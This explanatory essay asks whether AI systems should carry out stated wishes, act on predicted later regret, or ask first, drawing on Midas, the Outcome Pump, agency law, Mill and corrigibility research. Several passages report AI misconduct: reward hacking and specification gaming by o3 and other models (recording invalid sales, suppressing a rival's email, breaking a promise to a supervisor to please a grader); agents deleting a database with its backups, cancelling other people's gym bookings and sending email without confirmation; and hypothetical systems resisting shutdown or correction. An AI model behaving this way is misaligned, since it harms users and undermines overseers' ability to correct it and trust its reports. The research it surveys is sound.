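# Whether AI should act on stated wishes or anticipate later regret

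## Wishes, preferences and regret

People now ask AI systems to carry out tasks, such as booking a flight, deleting files or messaging a colleague, as well as to answer questions. Sometimes the system has reason to expect that the person will regret the result of a request. It could carry out the request anyway, do what it expects the person to be glad of later, or check with the person first. How it should choose is a question in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act in line with what people want or value.

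### King Midas and the robot

The usual illustration is the story of King Midas. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Midas returns the god Bacchus's foster-father to him, and Bacchus lets the king choose his own reward. Midas asks that whatever his body touches turn to gold. The bread he picks up then hardens into gold, and his watered wine runs over his lips as liquid gold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long used the story to explain what can go wrong when a machine pursues exactly the objective someone gave it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) summarized the moral as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an extract from the book *God AI*, uses the story to explain the danger of a badly thought-out prompt.

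Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016) quotes Russell on what a good robot would have said to Midas: "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" The robot adds that it is pretty sure Midas would not like that, and offers instead to turn a single object to gold whenever he points at it and says a magic word. The robot checks the wish with Midas, raises a consequence he had overlooked, and predicts how he will feel about it. This reflects Russell's view that a request is evidence of what a person wants and not "ground truth". He also calls a machine that knows exactly what people want an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview he gave that autumn.

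Russell's retelling leaves out a detail in Ovid's text. In the literal translation in Utah State University's *Midas and the Golden Touch*, Bacchus grants a gift that is "going to harm" and grieves that Midas had not sought better things. Midas has not yet touched anything, so Bacchus seems to foresee the regret and grant the wish anyway, perhaps because he had promised a free choice. A machine that only matches outcomes to words would grant the wish without predicting what Midas will think of it.

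### What the terms mean

Suppose a person tells an AI system, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday." The *stated wish* is the instruction as the person worded it. *Literal compliance* means satisfying the words of an instruction while ignoring anything they leave out. Here it might produce a ticket that saves four euros but requires spending a night in an airport in another country.

An *informed preference* is what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. For example, if the cheapest fare excludes a suitcase and adding one makes it more expensive than the next flight on the list, a traveller who knew this would want the next flight. The *later judgement* is what the person thinks of the result after living with it, perhaps on Monday, back at work and short of sleep. *Anticipated regret* is a forecast, made before acting, that the person will later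 judge that the system should not have carried out the wish. For example, the system might predict before paying that the traveller will regret this overnight connection, because they complained about two earlier ones.

Informed preferences are easily confused with later judgements. An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts, whereas a later judgement is one they actually make, perhaps still without knowing them. Informed preferences therefore cannot be observed directly. A traveller who pays a suitcase fee and never looks at the other fares may be content with a flight they would not have chosen had they compared them.

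A later judgement also differs from a rating given on the spot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions at odds with their values. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate when the potential for such effects was moderate or severe. People may like an answer now and think worse of it in a month, although the researchers acknowledge that some may simply want to defer.

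Psychologists use "regret" more narrowly than most people do. *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) describes it as the unpleasant feeling, mixed with self-blame, of realising or imagining that things would be better had one decided differently. It requires a decision of one's own. In an example the paper borrows, when the Tooth Fairy forgets a lost tooth, the child feels disappointment and the parents feel regret. If an AI system books a flight that the traveller hates, the traveller may be angry with the system and regret only their own part, such as wording the request carelessly or handing over the booking at all. In a study of dissatisfied customers by the same two psychologists, regret predicted switching to another provider and disappointment predicted complaining, so a company that counts complaints could miss a good deal of regret.

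A system cannot aim to prevent all regret. Zeelenberg and Pieters repeat an old argument that a bettor who loses regrets the bet, while one who wins can regret not betting more. People also regret what they failed to do, so refusing a request can lead to regret too. It therefore makes sense to define anticipated regret as a forecast that the person will judge that the system should not have done what it did, rather than a forecast of a passing feeling. In machine learning, "regret" has a separate technical meaning, the shortfall from the best available choice. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it against a strategy that always picks the best option, and *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measures it against the best fixed decision in hindsight.

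### What an AI system could align with

The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. The flight to Lisbon shows how much they can differ.

| Target | What the system does | The flight to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Buys the lowest fare, whatever the journey is like |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Buys the lowest fare for a journey that a normal traveller would accept |
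| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Buys a direct flight, because the person has paid extra for one every time before |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Adds the suitcase fee to each fare and then compares |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Picks the flight that lets a tired person sleep |
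| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Gives weight to emissions, if the person or their society thinks these matter |

Gabriel moves down the list because each target has a flaw. An AI can take instructions too literally, and he reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that it should not. Intentions can be based on mistakes. Behaviour may be a better guide than what people say, since they do not always know what they want help with. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives a small example from email. People often mentioned quality and personalisation when they reflected on the task, but neither predicted which emails they preferred to have AI help with. One explanation the study offers is that wanting to avoid mental effort sounds unprofessional. But behaviour can also mislead, since addicts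 choose what harms them and people who have been deprived all their lives may have learned to want little.

Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but someone has to design the filter that identifies them, and observation cannot fully check it. A person can also know all the facts and still want something that will hurt them. An objective account of interests deals with that case but gives less weight to the person's own view. Something can also be in a person's interest, as theft sometimes is, without their being entitled to it, which is why Gabriel goes on to consider values.

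On Gabriel's list, doing what the person asked, sensibly understood, belongs with expressed intentions. Acting on what the person would later endorse belongs mostly with informed preferences, but it moves towards interests as soon as the system starts to decide for itself what is good for the traveller. The list leaves out later judgement, because informed preferences concern what an informed person would want, while a forecast of regret concerns what an actual person will think. It also leaves out asking, which is a way to find out what the person wants and could serve almost any of the six targets. Harm to other people is a separate matter, since a system may have good reason to refuse a request that its user would never regret.

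### Three sources of regret

People come to regret a wish for different reasons, and what would have helped in one case can be useless in another.

Midas did not know, or at least did not consider, that his power would apply to food. The remedy for this kind of regret is to warn the person of consequences they may not have foreseen. If Midas hears about the bread and still wants the gold, the system has at least removed the most obvious source of trouble. But ignorance produces regret only if the person eventually learns the truth. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which people adopted conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs that the assistant had endorsed, and then acted on them, in some cases by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these people still expressed belief and no regret, though some may have changed their minds later,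 since the method could detect only regret expressed within the same conversation. Even so, a lack of regret is weak evidence that carrying out the wish was a good idea.

Regret can also come from a change in what the person values. Suppose someone asks an assistant to delete every photograph of a former partner. They understand what deletion means and sincerely want it, but three years later they badly want the pictures back. A warning about the facts would not have helped much. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review the evidence that such shifts are ordinary. They describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals and commitments of identity to abstract values, and these layers can conflict. Hunger and arousal alter what people want within the hour. People plan to be patient while a temptation is far off and change their minds as it comes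 near. Over a lifetime, priorities move towards emotional stability and close relationships. Delay and reversibility are more useful than warnings for this kind of regret. For example, the assistant could move the photographs to an archive and delete them after a month.

Kanwal and Tran add that acting on a preference can change it. After people choose between two things, they tend to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A system that carries out a half-hearted wish may therefore help create the approval it later receives.

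Some regrets about values involve no change in those values. Sharma and colleagues found another group of about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". The senders had seen the words and sent them themselves. It is hard to say whether they lacked a fact, such as how the message would read with their name on it, or acted against values they had held all along. The researchers take the second view, though time to reread the draft might have helped in either case.

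The last source of regret is an action taken without permission. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret, which people can feel even when the result is good. They had 20 computer science undergraduates carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. When the task was to draft and send an email to a professor, most students thought the email adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for this task. It averaged 2.40 for checking which file to hand in as a final assignment, where the stakes were higher but the student still took the last step. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 said they were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling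 them.

An agent could correctly predict that the student will like the email and still cause the regret by sending it, so a better forecast would not have prevented this. The remedy is to show the draft and wait for approval. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review, so people who state a wish may not think they have given permission for the final step. The evidence is limited in some ways. The group was small and uniform, the email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks (3.70, where the others scored at least 4.30), and the students were asked to name the most confusing or risky part, which invites complaint. The ratings directly measure a wish to be asked, which is close to regret but not the same.

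### Three answers

A system that expects a person to regret a request can still carry it out, sensibly interpreted, on the grounds that the decision belongs to the person. It can instead act on what the person would later endorse. The most ambitious form of this approach is Eliezer Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which means what a person would want after specified improvements in knowledge, thought and character. Or the system can treat the request as evidence of what the person wants and ask before acting, as Russell's robot does. Russell and his colleagues have tried to capture this approach in assistance games, formal models in which a machine serves a person's goals while uncertain what they are.

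## Why literal compliance cannot foresee regret

A system that complies literally cannot adopt any of these three answers, because it never considers the regret when it decides. It cannot choose to carry out a wish despite the regret, act on the person's later view, or ask about that view. A simple model shows why the regret is left out of its decision.

### A system that only checks the words

In the model, an instruction is a test that every outcome either passes or fails. The system predicts the outcome of each plan, discards the plans whose outcomes fail, and carries out the remaining plan that uses the least of some resource, such as time, money or computing power. In symbols, the system chooses the plan *p* with the lowest *c*(*p*) among the plans for which *s*(*p*) = 1, where *c*(*p*) is the amount of the resource the plan uses, and *s*(*p*) is 1 if its outcome satisfies the words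 of the instruction and 0 if it does not.

Suppose someone tells the system, "Clear the old files off this drive," where "old" means that nobody has opened the file for two years. The drive also holds this month's work, and some of the old files are the only copies of family photographs.

| Plan | Satisfies the words? | Cost | What the owner finds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole drive | Yes | 1 minute | The photographs and this month's work are gone |
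| Delete only the largest old files | No | 3 minutes | Thousands of old files are still there |
| Delete every old file | Yes | 5 minutes | The photographs are gone |
| Move every old file to a backup drive | Yes | 40 minutes | Nothing is missing |

The system erases the whole drive, since that leaves no old files on it and takes a minute. It does not use the last column to choose. It would have done the same thing if the old files had been worthless and the owner had saved this month's work elsewhere, because the wording of the request and the time each plan takes would have been the same. Literal compliance can also turn out well by luck. If moving the files had been the quickest plan, the system would have moved them, and the owner would have been pleased.

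Long before language models, AI researchers worried about programs that follow orders literally. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. They worked within classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal and accepts any sequence that does.

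### What the system lacks

The system can predict that the drive will be empty, but it does not predict how the owner will feel about that later. It treats meeting the literal request as all that matters, so it has no uncertainty about what the owner wants and no reason to ask about anything the request leaves out.

The literal system has no reason to ask about regret because it lacks the relevant uncertainty. A question is useful to a system only if some answer would change its choice. If two drives are plugged in, the literal system may ask which one the owner means, since it cannot apply the test until it knows. It might also ask what counts as old. But it would gain nothing by asking, "Would you be upset to lose the photographs?" The same plans would satisfy the original instruction with the same effort whatever the owner said, so the system would still erase the drive. The value of information,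 which is how much the expected result improves if one learns something before choosing, is therefore zero. Asking also takes time, so the system does better by its own standard if it doesn't ask. The question that Russell's robot put to Midas about his food would have no value to it either.

The owner might reply with a new instruction, such as "Yes, so keep the photographs," which would change the test a plan must pass. But extra conditions can only rule plans out, so the best remaining plan can be no better than the best one before. A literal system that foresaw this reply, and still judged plans by the original instruction, would have a reason to avoid the conversation.

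A forecast alone would not give the system a reason to ask. If it were certain that the owner would regret losing the photographs and would rather wait 40 minutes, it could move the files without asking. A system has reason to ask about someone's wishes only when it gives weight to those wishes and is unsure what they are.

### Adding rules against harm

The obvious repair is to add the missing conditions by hand. Weld and Etzioni did this with "dont-disturb" constraints. One rule forbids the program to delete any file that has no copy on tape. Before adding an action, the planner checks each of its effects against every rule. If deleting a file would break the rule, the planner must either copy the file to tape first or find another way to free up space. These rules override orders, so the program refuses if it can free the space only by destroying valuable files.

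This would save the photographs, provided somebody thought of the rule beforehand. But the program could obey the rule by copying them to a tape that the whole office uses, since a rule about copies does not cover privacy. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the program has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes the world. They listed weakening these assumptions among the most important open problems.

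Weld and Etzioni also considered adding questions by hand. They call the familiar message asking whether you really want to delete all your files a primitive form of vigilance, their term for preventing a person from harming themselves. The designer has predicted that many people would regret deleting everything, so the message appears for everyone, including the owner who has just made two backups. Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find more vigilance of this kind extremely annoying.

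### The Outcome Pump and its regret button

A more general fix would be to let the person signal regret and build the system to avoid that signal, so that nobody has to list every possible harm. The best-known argument against this is Yudkowsky's thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. In your pocket is an Outcome Pump, a mindless device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you specify heads and toss a coin, you will see heads. You can also give outcomes different chances of triggering a reset. If heads has a 99% chance of triggering one and tails has a 1% chance, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general, the final probability of each future is proportional to its ordinary probability times its chance of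 escaping a reset.

The device does not understand English, but its scanners can match a photograph, so you hold up a picture of your mother and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. Then you press Enter. The gas main explodes, the building comes apart, and her shattered body flies rapidly away from where the centre used to be.

The Outcome Pump, a hypothetical device in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which you press the button is almost certain to be reset, so the Pump is extremely unlikely to do anything that upsets you enough to make you press it. But the button registers only a press, so the Pump can still produce a future you regret, such as one in which a burning beam crushes you as you reach for the button.

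The button fails because the device registers only whether it is pressed, and a press depends on more than regret. The person must also be alive, within reach of the button and quick enough to press it. As an invented example, suppose the building has already exploded, and that the person would ordinarily press the button 999 times in 1,000 and be stopped by a falling beam once in 1,000. Futures with a press avoid a reset one time in a million, and futures with a falling beam avoid one one time in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives the press a weight of about one in a million and the beam a weight of one in 10,000. The beam was almost a thousand times less likely than the press, but is now about a hundred times more likely.

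You would also leave the button unpressed if a firefighter carried your mother out safely, so the penalty does not rule out a good rescue. But it gives that rescue no advantage over an explosion followed by a falling beam that kills you before you can press the button, and the explosion takes her further from the building. How often the device kills its user would depend on how steeply the score rises with distance and how likely each event was to begin with. The story shows that penalising the regret signal is a different goal from preventing the regret, though it does not prove that every regret signal ends in disaster.

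Adding conditions does not help for long. If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky notes that you also care about her health, whether the rescue traumatises her, and to some extent the family dog that might die fetching help. You cannot tell in advance which of your values a particular plan will put at risk. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all your standards of judgement would be safe, but then you could tell it to do what you should wish for, or let it act without making a wish.

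In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, had once argued that a superintelligent machine would find it very hard to understand or predict human values. He called this false and pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. By his account, the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, or how long a full description of them would have to be. He said this affects what one would have to get a superintelligence to want, not what it could understand.

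### Whether language models are literal

The note came after a long argument about language models, which do not interpret requests the way the Outcome Pump does. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. He accepted that researchers at MIRI had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. But he objected that they had also treated it as hard to write down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. He argued that one can largely get such a function by asking GPT-4. In the case of the drive, a language model could therefore fill in the last column of the table without anyone having to think of photographs in advance.

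Barnett and Yudkowsky agree that a machine can know what someone wants without pursuing it, since Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. They disagree mainly about what the earlier essays implied and how much of the problem the models have solved.

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier write that grasping the unstated context that makes a request sensible "is not yet among" AI's skills. They cite an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's bookings.

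In July, Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* proposed measuring the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. A "Dionysus" genie takes the words literally and produces the wrong result, for example by changing your phone number when you ask it to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie produces the right result but does harm along the way, for example by hacking the airline to book your flight. In the model of literal compliance, both failures happen because the wording of the request doesn't rule them out.

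Schneier and Raghavan would include in each task an option that satisfies the words of the request but that a reasonable person would reject. The agent would work in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools it could misuse and some tasks it could not complete honestly. Testers would run the same model with different amounts of freedom to act, because the software around a model determines which tools it can use and how much it can do without checking back. They would score the agent on its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Schneier and Raghavan add that testers should not measure genie behaviour alone, because a model could get a perfect score by refusing, stalling or asking too many clarifying questions.

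The coefficient would count the erased drive as a failure, but it does not measure regret. A reasonable person would not fault an agent for deleting a former partner's photographs on request, even if the user later wanted them back. Conversely, the gym member may be delighted with a place that someone else lost. The coefficient belongs with expressed intentions on Gabriel's list of targets, and a system could score perfectly on it without predicting anyone's later judgement.

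Schneier and Raghavan believe that no major benchmark measures whether AI does what people mean, but *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), published five months earlier, comes fairly close. It tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks with unstated requirements. One example, "Delete old documents to free up space", is almost the same as the drive request. The user expects the agent to spare active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the category that covers irreversible actions such as deletion, with 50.0%.

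These figures make the models look worse than they would on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they counted a single missed requirement as failure. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of a task's requirements. The agents also could not ask the user anything. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed, a common pattern was that it acted without looking. An agent that never checks whether a backup exists can destroy the only copy of a file even if it knows that people hate losing files. The results are consistent with Barnett's view that models know what people generally want, but they suggest that models often don't use this knowledge when they plan.

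### Predicting regret and being moved by it

Sometimes a system does know what the user wants and acts against it anyway. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program, and o3 planned to find the answer that the scoring software had already computed and submit that instead. When the testers then asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Because the testers asked after o3 had produced the plan, its answers do not prove that it had the user's intention in mind while planning, but they do show that it could recognise the conflict when asked. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that its actions did match what the user wanted.

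This also happens outside coding. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users or developers did not intend. Five of these involved no coding. In one, an agent could meet a sales quota on the last day of the quarter only by recording invalid sales. In another, an email assistant had to decide whether its user should read a message recommending a better email assistant. Every leading model they tested exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings. Telling the models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced the behaviour substantially but did not end it.

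The same study compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Exploitation rose by 32% to 170%. A model can come to understand requests better and still behave more like a literal system if its training rewarded it for passing the test.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whose wishes a model follows by changing what it believed two parties wanted. They used intermediate versions of o3 that had received no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers, rewarded completing the task. Another copy learned the reverse. Each then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit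 promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was able to keep the promise, and it often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning, but its beliefs about its developers' wishes affected its behavior much less than its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar preference for the grader over users in tests of coding style. The experiment did not involve regret or test the product that OpenAI released, but it shows that a system can have a correct belief about what someone wants and give that belief little weight.

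That weight can be added to the model of the drive. Suppose the system forecasts a 95% chance of regret if it erases everything, 60% if it deletes every old file, and 2% if it moves the files to a backup. It takes the number of minutes each plan requires, adds the chance of regret multiplied by the weight, and chooses the plan with the lowest total. The weight is the number of minutes it would work to avoid regret that was certain to occur. If the weight is below about 11 minutes, the system still erases the drive. Between about 11 and 60 minutes, it deletes the old files and loses the photographs. Above about 60 minutes, it moves the old files to the backup. The forecast is the same in all three cases.

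With a weight of zero, the system makes the same choice as the literal one, but a designer could have a reason for setting it there. Someone who believes people are entitled to make their own mistakes might build a system that forecasts the owner's regret, warns them about the photographs, and then deletes the files if they still want them deleted.

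## The case for doing what the person asked

A system can do what a person asked without taking the request too literally. It interprets the request sensibly, warns the person once about any consequence they may have missed, and then complies even if it still predicts they will regret it. Repeating the warning until the person gives up would override them.

Serious defenders of obedience want AI to do what people mean by their instructions. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), wants AI systems to follow "not just the words but our intent" and to carry that intent reasonably into new situations. The alignment researcher Seth Herd calls his version "do what I mean and check". In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he compares such a system to a good employee. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,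 is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) When the boss first asks for reports, the employee confirms which ones to prepare, where to get the information and when to finish. If the boss wants higher sales of one product, the employee doesn't get them by taking customers from another. Even if the employee is quite certain that the boss deep down wants a vacation, they ask before arranging a month's cover.

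The vacation example shows how this view differs from acting on what the person would later endorse. Even if the employee is right and the boss comes back grateful, Herd argues, the boss would probably still dislike having someone else make the decision. This is much like the delegation regret that the computer science students described.

### How the law reads an instruction

Lawyers have had to work out in detail what it means to follow instructions sensibly. In US law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not legislation but which courts often follow. Section 8.09, in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires agents to stay within their authority and comply with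 all lawful instructions.

Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, covers how to read those instructions. An agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, along with anything necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows that the principal gives a word a particular meaning, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. In the casebook's example, an agent driving a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but not a gaming system. By the same test, an agent told to "clear the old files off this drive" has no authority to erase this month's work.

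An agent must infer "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done", according to the official comments on section 2.02, which Noam Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Kolt notes that an agent must sometimes ask for clarification. But the law doesn't require an agent to ask whenever instructions are incomplete. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl discuss an agent with an urgent delivery and no directions about how to send it. They conclude that the agent probably had implied authority to pay for an expensive courier.

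The rules leave little room for a forecast of regret. Under section 2.01, authority depends on whether the agent reasonably believes, at the time of acting, that the principal wishes them to act. Section 3.09 comes closer to allowing such a forecast, since it ends an agent's authority when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". If the airline announces a strike before the agent has paid for the flight to Lisbon, the agent should probably stop. But that is a judgement about what the traveller would agree to now. An agent who only expects the traveller to be tired and cross on Monday still has authority to buy the ticket.

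These legal rules are a model for AI systems but do not bind them, because a program is not a person and has no wages or reputation to lose. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering can partly make up for this. In client-server architectures, for example, one program has to request services from another, and they consider some of these controls arguably stronger than the legal constraints on a human agent. A bank's server can reject any payment above a set limit, regardless of why the AI agent requested it.

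### A right to make mistakes

The best-known argument for letting people make their own mistakes is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good. He did allow advice, argument and even pleading.

One of Mill's examples closely resembles a policy of warning and then obeying. If a man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to give way and there is no time to warn him, Mill says anyone may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, he should be "only warned of the danger; not forcibly prevented from exposing himself to it", since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

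Mill was writing about force, though, and an assistant that declines to delete some photographs isn't forcing anyone, because the owner can still delete them by hand. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) defines paternalism as requiring interference with a person's liberty of action, so by that definition a refusal like this may not be paternalistic.

Seana Shiffrin gives a broader account in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). On her account, paternalism is substituting your own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly theirs, because you think yours is better. Refusing to help can qualify. This fits the assistant better, since it has no stake in the photographs and refuses only because of what it predicts the owner will want. The practical difference between refusing and preventing also shrinks as people do more of their business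 through AI systems. The argument is strongest against a system that secretly does something else, such as archiving the photographs and reporting that it has deleted them, because the owner then loses the choice without finding out.

Mill also argued that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An assistant may remember that a traveller complained about two overnight connections but not know that an old friend of theirs lives near the airport where the third would be.

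This argument is weaker than the appeal to a right, because it depends on who knows more. The email study showed that people can be poor judges of which tasks they want help with, and an assistant with ten years of someone's messages might predict some of their reactions better than they can. If so, the assistant no longer has reason to obey the traveller on the grounds that the traveller knows better. The traveller would still have the right to decide, since that right would not be worth much if it covered only correct decisions.

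### Checking what the system did

An instruction gives people something to check the result against. If an assistant deletes the wrong folder, the owner can compare the request with the log and see what went wrong. But if it refuses to delete the owner's photographs because it predicts regret, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right, because the photographs are still there.

A developer can check an AI assistant's forecasts of regret when the assistant does what the person asked. Suppose it carries out 100 requests after giving each an 80% chance of regret. If about 80 of the people regret their requests, the forecasts were good. But once the assistant starts refusing such requests, the developer can no longer see whether people would have regretted them, and the forecasts could get worse without anyone noticing.

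Following stated wishes matters for control as well as for blame. Desai and Riedl quote a comment in the Restatement of Agency that a principal's right of control presupposes that the principal can continue to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. An agent that acts on forecasts of regret is harder to assess, partly because the forecasts can hide other motives. If an assistant won't cancel a subscription and says the user would miss it, the user can't easily tell whether that is the real reason or whether it refused because the developer earns a commission.

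Interpreting a request sensibly takes judgement, as predicting regret does. The words of the request do not settle whether the expensive courier was a good choice. Still, the principal can dispute the agent's interpretation by explaining what they meant, whereas they have no special authority about how they will feel in three years. Half of Barak's proposal is also about honest reporting, which means that people should be able to get an accurate account of an AI system's reasoning, actions and observations in as much detail as they want. Without that, a system could disobey and claim to have obeyed.

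### Keeping the system correctable

The safety argument is that developers will probably get something wrong, and a system that follows instructions is easier to correct. Suppose they build a system to spare people regret, but its model of regret is slightly wrong. A user notices it doing something odd and tells it to stop. The system predicts that the user will regret stopping it, and carries on. Its goal gives it no reason to treat this order differently from a request to delete photographs, so the mistake also keeps the user from correcting it. A system whose goal is to follow instructions has a reason to stop, and its developers can then repair it.

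Herd thinks this makes instruction-following a safer first target for advanced AI than human values. Developers would not have to settle what is good for people before switching the system on. They could ask it what it expects a plan to do, correct its misunderstandings and change their minds as it becomes more capable. He assumes its abilities grow gradually, over months or years, and says the approach would be much less attractive if they went from human to superhuman very quickly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that even a small flaw in a system's own long-term goals may be dangerous if it pursues them extremely hard, while safe instruction-following can survive more imperfection.

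*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. "Corrigible" means easy to correct, and a corrigible model would also be obedient, because giving orders is one way people correct a system. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, holds that even a system that knows what these people want deep down should not pursue it without their direction.

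He illustrates the difference with a gamble. A system has one chance to act and cannot reach its principal. The action has a 60% chance of a result worth 100 to the principal and a 40% chance of an irreversible mistake worth −100. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so a system that maximises the principal's satisfaction goes ahead. A corrigible system acts only if the principal has already ordered the action and confirmed that they understand the risk. Otherwise it does nothing, giving up 20 points on average to avoid the risk of an irreversible mistake.

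A system that follows instructions may still resist correction, as Herd explains in a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. Suppose training has taught a system to complete its latest instruction, which is to fetch coffee. A new instruction would stop it from fetching the coffee, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from giving one. Developers could make it care more about the next instruction than the current one, but then it would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't follow instructions while it is off. Herd suggests ranking the system's priorities: first shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the last one. He admits this "feels uncomfortably like a clumsy hack".

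Herd also worries that a very obedient system may obey an impostor, or a user who has learned how to talk it out of its restrictions. Another of his concerns is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and nobody knows how these aims will combine in a system that remembers and reconsiders its goals. He now thinks instruction-following will be harder to achieve than he first believed, though probably still easier than giving AI human values, and more likely to be what developers try. He says he would probably vote for instruction-following, while protesting that nobody should be building AGI yet.

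Harms's proposal might avoid the coffee problem, since a system that aims at being correctable has no separate goal involving the coffee. But according to notes on Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms, there had been essentially no empirical work on the idea, including benchmarks, training runs and papers. The safety argument therefore gives good reason to distrust systems that override people, but less reason to think anyone can yet build a reliably obedient one.

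### The misinformed request

A defender of obedience would treat most mistakes as Mill treats a person about to cross an unsafe bridge, by warning them and then letting them decide. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight without knowing that it excludes a suitcase has not chosen to pay the extra fee, so the system should tell them about it. If they still want that flight, the system should book it.

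The law of agency has a useful standard for such a warning. When an agent wants consent to something that would otherwise breach the duty of loyalty, such as selling their own property to the principal, section 8.06 requires the agent to disclose the facts that they know or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The agent need not disclose these facts if the principal has shown that they already know them or do not want to know them. The rule covers conflicts of interest rather than bad ideas in general, but it would also work well for an AI system, which would mention what could change the person's mind unless the person told it not to.

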